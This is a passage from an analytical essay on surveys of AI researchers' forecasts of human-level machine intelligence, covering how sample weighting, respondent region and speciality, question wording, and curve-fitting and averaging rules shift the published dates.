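Grace and colleagues also counted every respondent equally in 2023, when the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. They invited everyone on their list, so they didn't have to correct for unequal chances of being invited. In 2022 they had invited a random half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors, because they shared the addresses with another survey. This didn't require weights either, because halving every group at random keeps the proportions the same, apart from chance.

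The organisers also counted each person once, even if he or she had published at several of the six venues. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 529 had published both at one of the two original venues and at one of the four added in 2023. Under the rule of the 2012–13 poll, these people could have counted more than once.

Counting authors equally has the unintended effect of giving research areas that need large teams more weight per paper than areas where people work alone or in pairs. A paper with twenty authors adds twenty names to the list, while a theorist's solo paper adds one. Dividing each paper's weight among its authors would make papers count equally and give theorists more influence over the pooled date.

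Whether any such correction matters depends on two things:

$$\text{shift}=(\text{share of population}-\text{share of respondents})\times\text{gap in forecasts}$$

The gap is the difference between one group's average forecast and everyone else's. The shift is zero if the group has the right share of respondents or if its members give the same dates as other people.

The choice of venues makes almost no difference to the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Authors from the two original conferences and those who had published only at the added venues differed by about a quarter of a year on when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, so no weighting of the two groups can move the date by more than that. For the full automation of labor (FAOL), the gap was about six years. Even so, changing one group's share by 20 percentage points would move the FAOL date by little more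 than a year, which is small for an event that respondents put in 2116.

Of the characteristics compared between respondents and non-respondents in 2023, only region is clearly associated with different predicted dates for HLMI. Grace and colleagues have the region of undergraduate study for 1,609 people who answered the HLMI question. Of these, 624 (39%) had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest combined. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited.

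A group that makes up 39% of respondents after replying at 84% of the average rate must be about 0.39/0.84, or 46%, of the people invited. Giving it that share would move the average forecast by

$$(0.46-0.39)\times11\approx0.8\text{ years}$$

The correction makes the date less than one year earlier and reduces precision very little. Each answer from someone who had studied in Asia would get a weight of about 1.19, and each of the others about 0.88. Because these weights are close to 1, the effective sample size falls only from 1,609 to about 1,570.

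This calculation treats where people work and where they studied as the same. The 84% figure covers people who seemed, from public information, to be in Asia, while the 11-year gap concerns people who took their first degree there. Many researchers study in China or India and then move to the United States or Europe. If they reply about as readily as their new colleagues, the group educated in Asia is less under-represented than calculated, and the correction should be smaller still.

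The 84% is estimated from samples of a few hundred people, so it could be off by a good deal. If the true figure were 70%, the shift would still be less than two years. The calculation also assumes that non-respondents in each region share the respondents' views, and that people with no recorded region resemble the others. It adjusts an average of years, whereas the published date comes from averaged probability curves, which won't move by exactly the same amount.

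These assumptions are unlikely to make a small correction large, because the possible range is narrow. If every author had studied in Asia, the average would be less than seven years earlier, and if none had, it would be a little over four years later. Most authors in each region did not respond, and their answers could make a bigger difference, but regional weights can't correct for that.

Correcting for employer, citations, sex and region together can produce large weights, because the weights multiply. Researchers in industry replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, and so did authors with at least 1,000 citations. If the two effects are independent, people in both groups replied at less than half the average rate and would need a weight of more than 2. Yet citations and most of the other characteristics had no significant link with HLMI dates, and weighting for something unrelated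 to the answer makes the result less precise without making it more accurate.

### Which population the weights should restore

Post-stratification needs the number $N_g$ for every group, and the calculation works whatever the source of that number. For the 2012–13 poll, the obvious source is the number of people invited, which was 250 for the Greek association because it had that many members, and 100 for the most-cited authors because Müller and Bostrom stopped at a round number. If they had invited the top thousand authors and got the same median, that group's share of the weight would have risen from 18% to 69%, and the average of the group medians would have moved from 2048 to 2049. Weighting by invitations gives an accurate picture of the views of the people invited, but they are not the population of interest, and few people would design a panel of world experts in which nearly half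 the weight goes to researchers in Greece.

The 2023 author survey has a more natural population, the people who published at six venues in one year. Weights can make its respondents more representative of those authors, but they can't add people who were never on the list. To represent the researchers who build the most advanced systems instead, the organisers would need to know how many there are and have enough of them among the respondents. Giving very large weights to a handful of company researchers would create the same problem as with the 26 Greek respondents.

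Pew Research Center surveyed both the public and AI experts, whom it defined as people in the United States whose work relates to AI and who had presented or published at any of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024, from NeurIPS to the AI in Finance Summit in New York. Pew found 8,377 names and 7,933 e-mail addresses, and 1,013 eligible people answered. It weighted the public's answers but not the experts', because there is "no definitive source of population benchmarks for this group", and it warns that the results represent only the experts who responded. The unweighted results still weight the groups implicitly, because a research conference with thousands of authors supplies far more names than a business meeting with a few dozen speakers.

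A definition based on experience makes the population even harder to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of a 272-member panel run from MIT. The organisers looked for people with "substantial knowledge, professional experience, or research contributions" concerning harms from AI, and two years in a relevant job could be enough to qualify. They e-mailed people from a database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, searched professional networks, and let people volunteer through a public form. Through the database and nominations, they invited 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272, the remaining 109 came through the other two routes, and nobody can say how many more people might have joined that way, so $N_g$ can't be determined for this group.

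One alternative is to report each group's forecasts separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* does this for experts, superforecasters (people chosen for their accurate record in forecasting tournaments) and the public, so readers can see where the groups disagree and decide whom to believe. Müller and Bostrom also published their results by group, so anyone can work out how different weights would change the combined result. But journalists and policymakers usually want a single date, and a reader who picks one group's date gives that group all the weight.

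Organisers who pool the answers can at least choose the weights before seeing them. Otherwise, someone could defend weights that produce the date they prefer, arguing for counting only published researchers to get a late date, or only the people who have thought hardest about general AI to get an early one. Counting every respondent equally prevents this, though each group's weight is then partly accidental. Weights could also be based on accuracy instead of each group's share of the population, but organisers would then need a record of each person's past forecasts.

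Choosing the weights in advance still means choosing a population. It could be everyone who publishes on AI, or everyone who has studied the question seriously, including some philosophers and economists. It could also be the people whose decisions most affect how fast AI advances, in which case a few hundred employees of a few companies might deserve most of the weight. Pollsters can weight a survey of American adults because a census counts them and there is little dispute about who is an adult. There is no census of AI experts, and taking one would first require deciding who counts as an expert.

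## How far forecasts differ between kinds of respondent

Recruiting too many people of one kind changes a survey's forecast only if their forecasts differ from everyone else's. Several teams have measured such differences, and their results only partly match the usual complaints. People who work on general AI expect it sooner than other AI researchers, perhaps by ten or twenty years. But among published researchers surveyed in 2016, forecasts differed by 44 years between those who took their first degree in Asia and those who took it in North America.

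### Researchers who aim at general AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the people who made them into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. It converts each prediction into one year, roughly the first in which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. The table gives each group's median for predictions made since 2000. The number of predictions comes from AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*.

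| Group | Statements | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than the median researcher in other areas of AI. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by only about five years, but the least optimistic researchers in other areas expected it at least sixty years later than the least optimistic AGI researchers.

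That comparison uses only 29 statements made over at least twelve years. Someone who said "in thirty years" in 2001 counts as eleven years more optimistic than someone who said the same in 2012, although both thought the event was equally far away.

The people in the collection also chose to state their forecasts publicly. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the others won't, so a collector finds only the early dates. This bias could affect some groups more than others. AGI researchers discuss the subject whatever date they expect, while a computer-vision specialist who expects nothing before 2150 has little reason to say so. If the collection is missing such specialists, the true gap is wider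 than 18 years.

A 2018 survey avoids both problems because both kinds of researcher answered the same questions in the same summer. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues at Auburn University approached random attendees at ICML and IJCAI in Stockholm, and at a joint conference on human-level AI (HLAI) in Prague that included that year's AGI conference. They avoided the term AGI and asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, with separate questions about many narrow systems and a single broad one.

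The attendees in Prague gave significantly earlier dates than those in Stockholm on all five questions, and narrower ranges, after the organisers controlled for job, region and gender. This comparison, which the early polls lacked, shows that forecasts depend on who is asked even when the wording stays the same, but it doesn't show why. Only 45 people from Prague completed the survey, compared with 119 from Stockholm. (The paper reports completion rates of 50.6% for Prague and 37.5% for Stockholm, but 45 of the 120 people invited in Prague is 37.5%.) Forecasts also differed by group in the 2012–13 poll, where the four groups' dates spanned ten years and the AGI participants were at the early end.

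### Experts and the public

In MIRI's collection, people outside AI expected human-level AI fifty years later than AI researchers did. The AI researcher Toby Walsh found the opposite in the survey behind *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. He questioned 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 people who had read an online article about Libratus, a program that beat professional poker players. The readers' median 50% year for HLMI was 2039. The medians for the two expert groups were 2061 and 2065, more than twenty years later. (Later accounts disagree about which group gave which date. *Forecasting Transformative AI* has the AI authors at 2065, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* has them at 2061.)

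Neither set of non-experts represents the public. The "others" in MIRI's collection are six people who had some reason to make a public statement about AI. Walsh's readers had opened a story about a machine beating people at poker and then volunteered for a survey. The opposite results may therefore reflect where the organisers found their non-experts more than how expertise affects a forecast.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions from an earlier version of MIRI's collection and could not distinguish the experts' dates from the non-experts'. This is compatible with the medians in the table. Grouping AGI researchers with other AI researchers as experts mixes early dates with later ones, and so does grouping futurists with everyone else as non-experts.

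AI Impacts says that if experts and lay people gave the same dates, this would be evidence that the experts have no relevant expertise, but only weak evidence, because lay people may get their dates from experts.

Specialists in neighbouring fields agree much more closely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares Walsh's results with those of machine-learning authors surveyed in 2016, whose median answer to an almost identical question was 2057. The medians for machine learning, AI and robotics all fall within eight years of each other. Adding roboticists to a survey of machine-learning authors will probably not change the date much, but adding many lay readers could. Lay readers made up almost two-thirds of Walsh's respondents, so a single median for the whole survey would mostly have reflected their answers.

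### Venue and region among published authors

Where authors publish makes almost no difference to their dates for HLMI. In 2023, NeurIPS or ICML authors and the rest differed by only a quarter of a year. Grace and colleagues also compared the two groups on 37 other milestones, and only three of the 38 gaps exceeded a year: 6.3 years for FAOL, 4.5 for beating professional testers at every Atari game, and 1.3 for telephone banking. With so many comparisons, a few large gaps could easily be due to chance.

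The region where a researcher took a first degree matters much more. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also gives the figures for the two countries with the most respondents, 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. The published date of 2061 would have been about 2090 if everyone in the survey had been educated in North America, and about 2046 if everyone had been educated in Asia.

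The 2016 gap is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. In a regression that controlled for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question, North Americans forecast a wait 2.9 times as long as people who had studied in Asia did. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 1.9 to 4.3. Europeans forecast a wait 1.7 times as long as the Asian group did.

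Later surveys found the same pattern, though less strongly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) reports that in the 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, people who had studied in Asia gave forecasts 49% shorter than North Americans did. The difference was no longer significant in a second model that also included features of the survey, such as the form of the question. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia gave forecasts 11 years shorter than those from all other regions combined. With an average forecast of about 24 years, that means roughly 17 years for the Asian group and 28 for the rest, or about 40% shorter. The corresponding figure for 2016 was 59%, but that comparison was with North America alone. The gap may have narrowed since then, but the different comparison groups make it impossible to tell.

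The regional gap also depends on the question. The table shows the 2016 medians, in years, for the automation of particular jobs and of all labor.

| Event | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| Full automation of labor | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

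Respondents from Asia and North America almost agreed on when machines would be able to drive lorries, which companies were already testing without drivers, but their forecasts for the automation of all labor differed by 64 years. General optimism doesn't explain every difference between the groups, since Europeans expected machines to replace AI researchers sooner than the other two groups did.

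All these respondents had published at the same two conferences, and many of those who had studied in Asia had since moved elsewhere. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and works in California reads the same papers as their American colleagues, so technical knowledge seems unlikely to explain a difference of decades between their forecasts. Forecasts by people who publish in machine learning can evidently differ a lot for other reasons. These might include attitudes to technology or different readings of an English question, but the surveys don't show which.

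The 2016 respondents' mix of regions was about right, though. Of them, 30.5% had studied in Asia, compared with 34.3% of a sample of non-respondents. Correcting the imbalance would have moved the forecast date earlier by at most a little over a year.

The imbalance was larger when Zhang and colleagues recontacted the 2016 respondents three years later. Only 14% of those who responded again had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not respond. The researchers could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. In 2016, those 49 had given HLMI a 50% chance by 2062, four years later than the researchers' reanalysis gave for the full 2016 sample. The loss of respondents who had studied in Asia may explain the gap, but it could also be due to chance because the group was so small.

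### Citations and time in the field

Neither the 2016 survey nor the 2023 one found that citations or seniority had a significant effect on forecasts. The groups may agree, or the surveys may have been too small to detect a disagreement. The results therefore don't settle whether eminent researchers would give different dates from other people, as critics who want to hear more from them presumably expect.

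Grace and colleagues divided respondents into quarters by citation count and by time in the field. The quarters contained only 53 to 63 people for citations and 36 to 65 for time in the field, probably because the organisers had looked up careers for only a sample of 369 respondents. To estimate what such groups could reveal, one needs to know how much individual answers vary. The paper's comparison of the 2022 and 2023 surveys gives an indication. For respondents who received the fixed-probabilities question, the average 50% year moved by 12.5 years after the most extreme answers were set aside, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4. If half of the 2022 respondents received that form, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 34 years between individuals. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 55 people is then

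$$34\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{55}+\frac{1}{55}}\approx6.5\text{ years}$$

Forecasts from the most-cited and least-cited quarters of respondents would have to differ by about 13 years for the difference to be statistically significant. The true difference would have to be about 18 years for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Seniority could therefore matter as much as region did in 2023 without producing a significant result.

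The estimates from the 2016 regression are similarly uncertain. Citation counts one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale) were associated with forecasts about 10% shorter, but the data are compatible with anything from 30% shorter to 17% longer. For seniority, the range is from 15% shorter to 42% longer. If a less senior respondent expected HLMI in 45 years, a more senior one might expect it anywhere from seven years earlier to nineteen years later.

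Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents had a lower h-index (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it) than non-respondents, and were more likely to work at universities. The shortage of highly cited people wouldn't affect the forecasts if they gave the same dates as everyone else. The surveys provide no evidence that their dates differ, but can't rule out a gap of a decade or more. The comparisons also provide little information about veterans, because half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area for five years or less.

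### How much these gaps could move a date

The next table shows how far the average date would move if one group's share of the respondents rose by 20 percentage points and the other group's fell by the same amount. A shift this large is realistic, since AGI participants were over-represented by about that much in the 2012–13 replies.

| Groups compared | Gap in years | People compared | Effect of a 20-point change |
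|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and other AI researchers (public statements) | 18 | 13 and 16 | about 4 years |
| AI researchers and people outside AI (public statements) | 50 | 16 and 6 | 10 years |
| Lay readers and experts (Walsh) | 22 to 26 | 548 and 301 | about 5 years |
| Studied in Asia and in North America, 2016 | 44 | part of 259 | about 9 years |
| Studied in Asia and elsewhere, 2023 | 11 | 624 and 985 | about 2 years |
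| Original and added venues, 2023 | 0.25 | part of 1,714 | under a month |
| Most-cited and least-cited quarters, 2023 | none found, could be 18 | 57 and 53 | up to 4 years |

These figures are rough because the calculation strictly applies to averages, and many of the gaps are between medians. The largest effect comes from the comparison with the least evidence, which involves the six people outside AI. Among researchers, the share of AGI specialists could move the forecast date by a few years, and in 2016 the mix of regions could have moved it by about twice as much.

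### Interest and knowledge

AGI researchers give earlier dates, but we can't tell from that alone whether to correct for it. If they know something that others don't, giving them less weight makes the forecast worse.

The usual argument for distrusting AGI researchers' forecasts, which AI Impacts also makes, is that optimists are more likely to go into AI and, once there, to move into AGI. Suppose AI researchers' forecasts for human-level AI are spread evenly between 2030 and 2090, and those who forecast a date before 2060 are three times as likely to work on AGI as those who forecast a later one. The median forecast will then be 2050 among AGI researchers and 2060 across the field, even if nobody knows anything the others don't. AGI researchers also benefit from optimism because it helps them raise money and recruit colleagues.

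Ordinary AI researchers aren't necessarily neutral either, because a different kind of selection could make their dates too late. Someone who has spent fifteen years on one family of methods knows its weaknesses well and may judge the prospects of AI by what those methods can do, which is a poor guide if progress comes from a change of method. Such a person also has an interest in the current approach remaining important.

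AI researchers' views of their own profession may show something similar. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 mentions), ahead of science (77) and healthcare (56). They may have overestimated how hard their own work is to automate. They may also have known more about the difficult parts of their work than about those of nursing, or reasoned that people would still be needed to improve AI until everything else was automated.

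AI Impacts thinks the selection bias is probably no larger than the gaps between groups, or about two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers. This limit depends on an assumption about knowledge, because the gap combines several effects:

$$\text{gap}=\text{selection}+\text{interest}+\text{knowledge}$$

If learning more about AGI makes people expect it ten years later, selection and interest would have to make forecasts 28 years earlier to leave a gap of 18 years. AI Impacts accepts that expertise could push dates either way, and that it is hard to rule out as the explanation for the gap. Its estimate of the bias is therefore a reasonable guess, and the actual bias could be larger.

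A better study would have to vary one of the three effects while holding the others fixed. To test for selection, organisers could ask doctoral students for their forecast dates before they choose a specialism, and again some years later. If the students who went on to become AGI researchers had already given earlier dates than the rest, their work could not have caused that initial difference. The recontact study by Zhang and colleagues shows that following respondents over time is possible but would take a larger sample. The pooled date of its 49 matched respondents moved from 2062 to 2076, a fourteen-year change that was not statistically significant.

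A company could test whether knowledge explains its staff's forecasts by showing its unreleased systems to outside researchers who own no shares in it and have no prospect of a job there. If they then gave the same dates as the staff, knowledge would be the better explanation. A survey could test the effect of financial interest by following employees who sell their shares or leave for a university, since they lose most of their financial stake at once but keep what they have learned. None of the surveys discussed here has done either.

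Comparing industry with academia is a crude way to test the effect of financial interest, because company researchers usually differ from academics in knowledge too. Grace and colleagues publish no separate dates for the two groups, but region is the only characteristic they single out as affecting when people expected HLMI, so there is no sign that people who work for companies expect it much earlier. However, their check on dates would probably have missed any gap smaller than about 16 years if it used the same sample of careers as their check on citations and about a fifth of that sample worked in industry. Respondents in industry were slightly more hopeful about how HLMI would turn out. Their median probability for an extremely good outcome was 12.75%, compared with 10% in academia, and both groups gave 5% to an extremely bad one. "Industry" also covers every company whose staff publish,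 and most of those people have less at stake than employees of the firms trying to build general AI.

Founders have a clearer financial interest. *Forecasting Transformative AI* uses a regression to compare five other occupations with founders. People in research jobs forecast about twice as long a wait as founders did until AI could do half of all human tasks, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). For a single system that could do 99% of tasks, their forecasts were about 10% shorter than founders'. None of the differences between founders and the other occupations was significant for the median forecasts, and the standard errors are so large that even a forecast twice as long could have gone undetected. These results are some evidence against a huge effect of occupation, but they can't show whether founders are ten years too optimistic.

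### Familiarity with arguments about safety

Knowledge and prior belief are just as hard to separate in surveys about risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, about the dangers of AI. The survey did not ask when AGI would arrive, and its results on "timelines" are about when respondents thought AGI should be built.

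Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) and "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors). People who knew the terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Many respondents didn't know the terms well. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but the results section gives it as the share who knew the term well or fairly well.

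Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, which would produce the same correlation. Either explanation would also fit the 2023 author survey, in which respondents who had thought a lot about extinction risk gave it a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

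The closest thing to a forecast in Field's survey is the statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and safety researchers 1.86. Safety researchers were also the most likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57, against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for industry. This fits the idea that people disagree about dates partly because they disagree about whether AI needs a new method. But the published percentages and averages imply that about 57 academics, 14 people in industry and only seven or eight safety researchers gave these answers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. Responses to the "too far away" statement also depend on people's priorities as well as the dates they expect, since someone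 who expects AGI in forty years might well think it worth worrying about now.

Field also tested cause and effect more directly with a small experiment. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to conclude that the texts had an effect. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, one might expect a good summary of the argument to persuade more people. But a few minutes' reading is much less than years of study, and only 87 people continued past the reading, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

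## How question wording and averaging compare with the choice of sample

Rewording the question can shift the forecast date for HLMI more than most changes to who is invited. In the 2023 author survey, half the respondents were given probabilities and estimated the years by which HLMI would reach them. Their pooled forecast reached 50% after 17 years. The other half were given years and estimated the probability of HLMI by each, and their pooled forecast reached 50% after 34 years, as Grace and colleagues report. Both halves came from the same list and answered in the same two weeks.

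### Naming a year or giving a probability

The two forms look almost alike. In the 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts (2022) published, the fixed-probabilities form begins "How many years until you expect", and the fixed-years form begins "How likely is it that HLMI exists", with blanks for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. (The last figure should be 50, as it is for other events. The organisers made a typing error in 2016 and have kept it so that the surveys stay comparable.)

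*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data that AI Impacts published and lists the answers as respondents typed them. Among respondents who named a year, the median put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years ahead. If the answers were consistent, the median probability for 20 years ahead would also be 50%, but it was only 30%, and the median for 40 years ahead was 50%. The doubling from 20 to 40 years therefore appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting or averaging.

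The same thing happens with more ordinary events. Among people who gave probabilities, the median estimate was a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among people who named years, about 85% thought the chance would reach 50% by then.

According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the pooled forecasts in 2022 were 29 years for people who named years and 46 for people who gave probabilities, again a gap of 17 years. From 2022 to 2023, each group's forecast became 12 years shorter, close to the 13-year change in the combined date. Question form therefore affects the date a lot but the trend very little, as long as the organisers keep using the same forms. If they had asked only for years in 2022 and only for probabilities in 2023, they would have reported a move from 2051 to 2057. Readers might then have concluded that researchers had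 become more cautious after the release of ChatGPT.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that psychologists had found similar differences before, but without clear guidance on which form of question gives more accurate answers. The organisers therefore "simply average over the two framings". The published date of 2047 falls between 2040, from the people who named years, and 2057, from the people who gave probabilities.

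This also affects comparisons with older polls. Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040 came from fixed-probabilities questions, so the closest match in the 2023 data is the median answer of 20 years, or 2043, rather than the published 2047. On that comparison, the date hardly changed in a decade, although the later respondents were asked about a milestone that is harder to reach.

### Why random assignment makes the comparison cleaner

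Differences in knowledge, interest and prior optimism complicate any comparison between AGI researchers and their colleagues. But they can't explain the gap between question forms, because the organisers assigned the forms at random.

Random assignment keeps the differences between the halves small. In 2023, 875 people named years for HLMI and 837 gave probabilities. About 39% of respondents had taken their first degree in Asia, and with halves of this size, that share would typically differ by about 2.4 percentage points by chance. People who studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a difference of that size would shift the comparison by about a quarter of a year.

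The same reasoning covers traits that nobody measured. If individual 50% years have a standard deviation of about 34 years, a rough figure for these surveys, the typical chance difference between the halves is

$$34\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{875}+\frac{1}{837}}\approx1.6\text{ years}$$

The actual difference was about ten times as large.

Nonresponse doesn't explain the 17-year gap either, because the 85% of authors who didn't reply are missing equally from both halves. They might have been more or less sensitive to the wording than the people who answered, so the gap for the whole field could be somewhat larger or smaller. A confusing form could also have lost more of its respondents, since people could skip the question after seeing it and the organisers removed incomplete or impossible answers. There is no sign that this happened, as the two halves differ by 38 respondents, which is about what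 chance would produce.

Region had a larger effect than question form in the 2016 survey but a smaller one in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* includes both in the same regression for 2016. People who named years forecast a wait about 29% shorter than people who gave probabilities, with a 95% interval from 1% to 49% (calculated from the published standard error). Forecasts from North America and Asia differed by much more, a factor of 2.9. In 2023, question form doubled the wait, while region lengthened it by about two-thirds.

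### All tasks or all occupations

The organisers also randomly assigned respondents to forecast when HLMI or the full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive. In the 2023 survey, the pooled forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Because assignment was random, the 69-year gap isn't due to differences between the respondents either. But it is only partly an effect of wording, because the two questions differ in several ways and respondents may not think they describe the same event.

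AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) points out that respondents' forecasts are in an illogical order. The median forecast was 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for FAOL, although HLMI means machines can do every task, which would include every job. The median forecast for automating AI research, a single occupation, was also ten years later than the one for HLMI. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL.

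One difference is that the condition about science continuing without major disruption applies only to the HLMI question, so people who fear a war or an economic collapse should give later dates for FAOL. But this can't explain most of the gap. In Adamczewski's figures, the pooled forecast for FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, four years after the forecast for HLMI reaches 50%. For the condition alone to explain that, respondents would have to think there was at least a 60% chance of a disruption that would stop machines from reaching human level by 2051.

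The order of the questions is a more plausible cause, because respondents estimate when several individual occupations will be automatable before they estimate FAOL. In 2016 the median estimate for an occupation they expected to be among the last was 100 years, close to the 90 years for FAOL. Someone who has just said that one job won't be automatable for a century is unlikely to say that every job will be automatable in 40 years. People asked about HLMI are not reminded of such jobs, and they may be thinking of the tasks AI researchers usually work on.

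The FAOL date is more considered if the reminder brings up hard cases that people would otherwise forget, but HLMI is the better question if the reminder makes them dwell on one hard-to-automate occupation and ignore how quickly a general system might learn it. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. Organisers could measure the effect of question order by asking some people about FAOL without first asking about the other jobs.

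Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. This is a small sample, but it suggests that most readers see the earlier date without learning that a very similar question produced one 69 years later.

Small changes to the event being forecast can affect answers as much as changes to the form of the question. The conference attendees in *Forecasting Transformative AI* gave a median of 25 years for a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid to do. For 99% of tasks, the same group's median doubled to 50 years.

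The close agreement between the authors surveyed in 2016 and Walsh's experts is less reassuring because the two surveys defined HLMI differently. The 2016 organisers called Walsh's question almost identical to theirs, but *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* used the easier 2012–13 definition. The organisers themselves said that an easier event should get an earlier date, but Walsh's experts gave later dates. Either Walsh's experts were more sceptical than the dates alone suggest, or respondents paid little attention to the definition.

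### From three answers to a curve

The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each person's three answers has this density at time $t$:

$$f(t)=\frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}$$

The shape $k$ determines whether the probability is concentrated early or builds up to a later peak, and the scale $\theta$ stretches the curve over more or fewer years. If $F$ is the cumulative curve, and the respondent gave probabilities $p_1,p_2,p_3$ for years $t_1,t_2,t_3$, the organisers choose the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimise

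$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(p_j-F(t_j)\bigr)^2$$

The curve has only two adjustable numbers but three points to fit, so it usually misses at least one of them. Adamczewski found that poor fits tend to match two points closely and miss the 10% or 90% point badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That error adds little to the sum above, because it is less than 0.1 before squaring, but it changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. Adamczewski judged the fits extremely poor for more than 15% of the data.

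He tried a different measure of error, which penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily, and other families of curves, including flexible ones that pass through all three points. Neither changed the pooled forecast much, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. The raw answers also give a similar forecast. Among people who gave probabilities for HLMI, the mean was 34.7% for 20 years ahead and 54.6% for 40 years. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% after about 35 years, compared with 34 years from the fitted curves.

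### From many curves to one

The rule for combining the curves matters more. Averaging the years people gave for a 50% chance, instead of the probabilities in each year, would give absurd results, with a mean of 1,310 years for HLMI and about 784,000 years for FAOL. The organisers entered "never" as 100 million years, so three such answers among nearly 400 people are enough to produce a mean the size of the FAOL one.

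(The mean of 1,310 years for HLMI also implies that none of the 875 people who named years wrote "never" for the 50% chance. About 4% of respondents had done so in 2012–13, when the form included a box for it. The people were different too, but an organiser who offers "never" as an option probably gets it more often.)

The median avoids this problem. Adamczewski takes the median probability in each year, and he gets the same curve if he takes the median year for each probability.

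For HLMI, the two rules give similar 50% points. Among people who named years, the median answer was 20 years and the averaged curves gave 17. Among people who gave probabilities, the figures were 40 and 34 years. The choice of rule therefore moves the 50% point by about three to six years, and some of that difference may come from respondents' preference for round numbers.

The averaging rules produce results that differ more at the near and far ends of the forecast. A minority who expect HLMI very soon can raise the mean probability for the next decade while barely changing the median, and a minority who expect it very late can lower the mean for the distant future. For FAOL, the averaged curves reach 20% in 2051 but 80% only in 2843, because a large minority of respondents think it could take centuries.

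Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one person gives a 1% chance and another gives 10%, the geometric mean is 3.2% and the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the first person gives 0.1% instead, the geometric mean falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%. This sensitivity is attractive if people who write 0.1% have good reason to be so sure. But he couldn't apply the method directly to these data, because many respondents gave probabilities of 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can make the combined result 0% or 100%, whatever everyone else said.

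His preferred summary uses the median and the flexible curves, and weights the answers about HLMI and FAOL equally. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published method gives 2031, 2047 and 2110 for HLMI alone.

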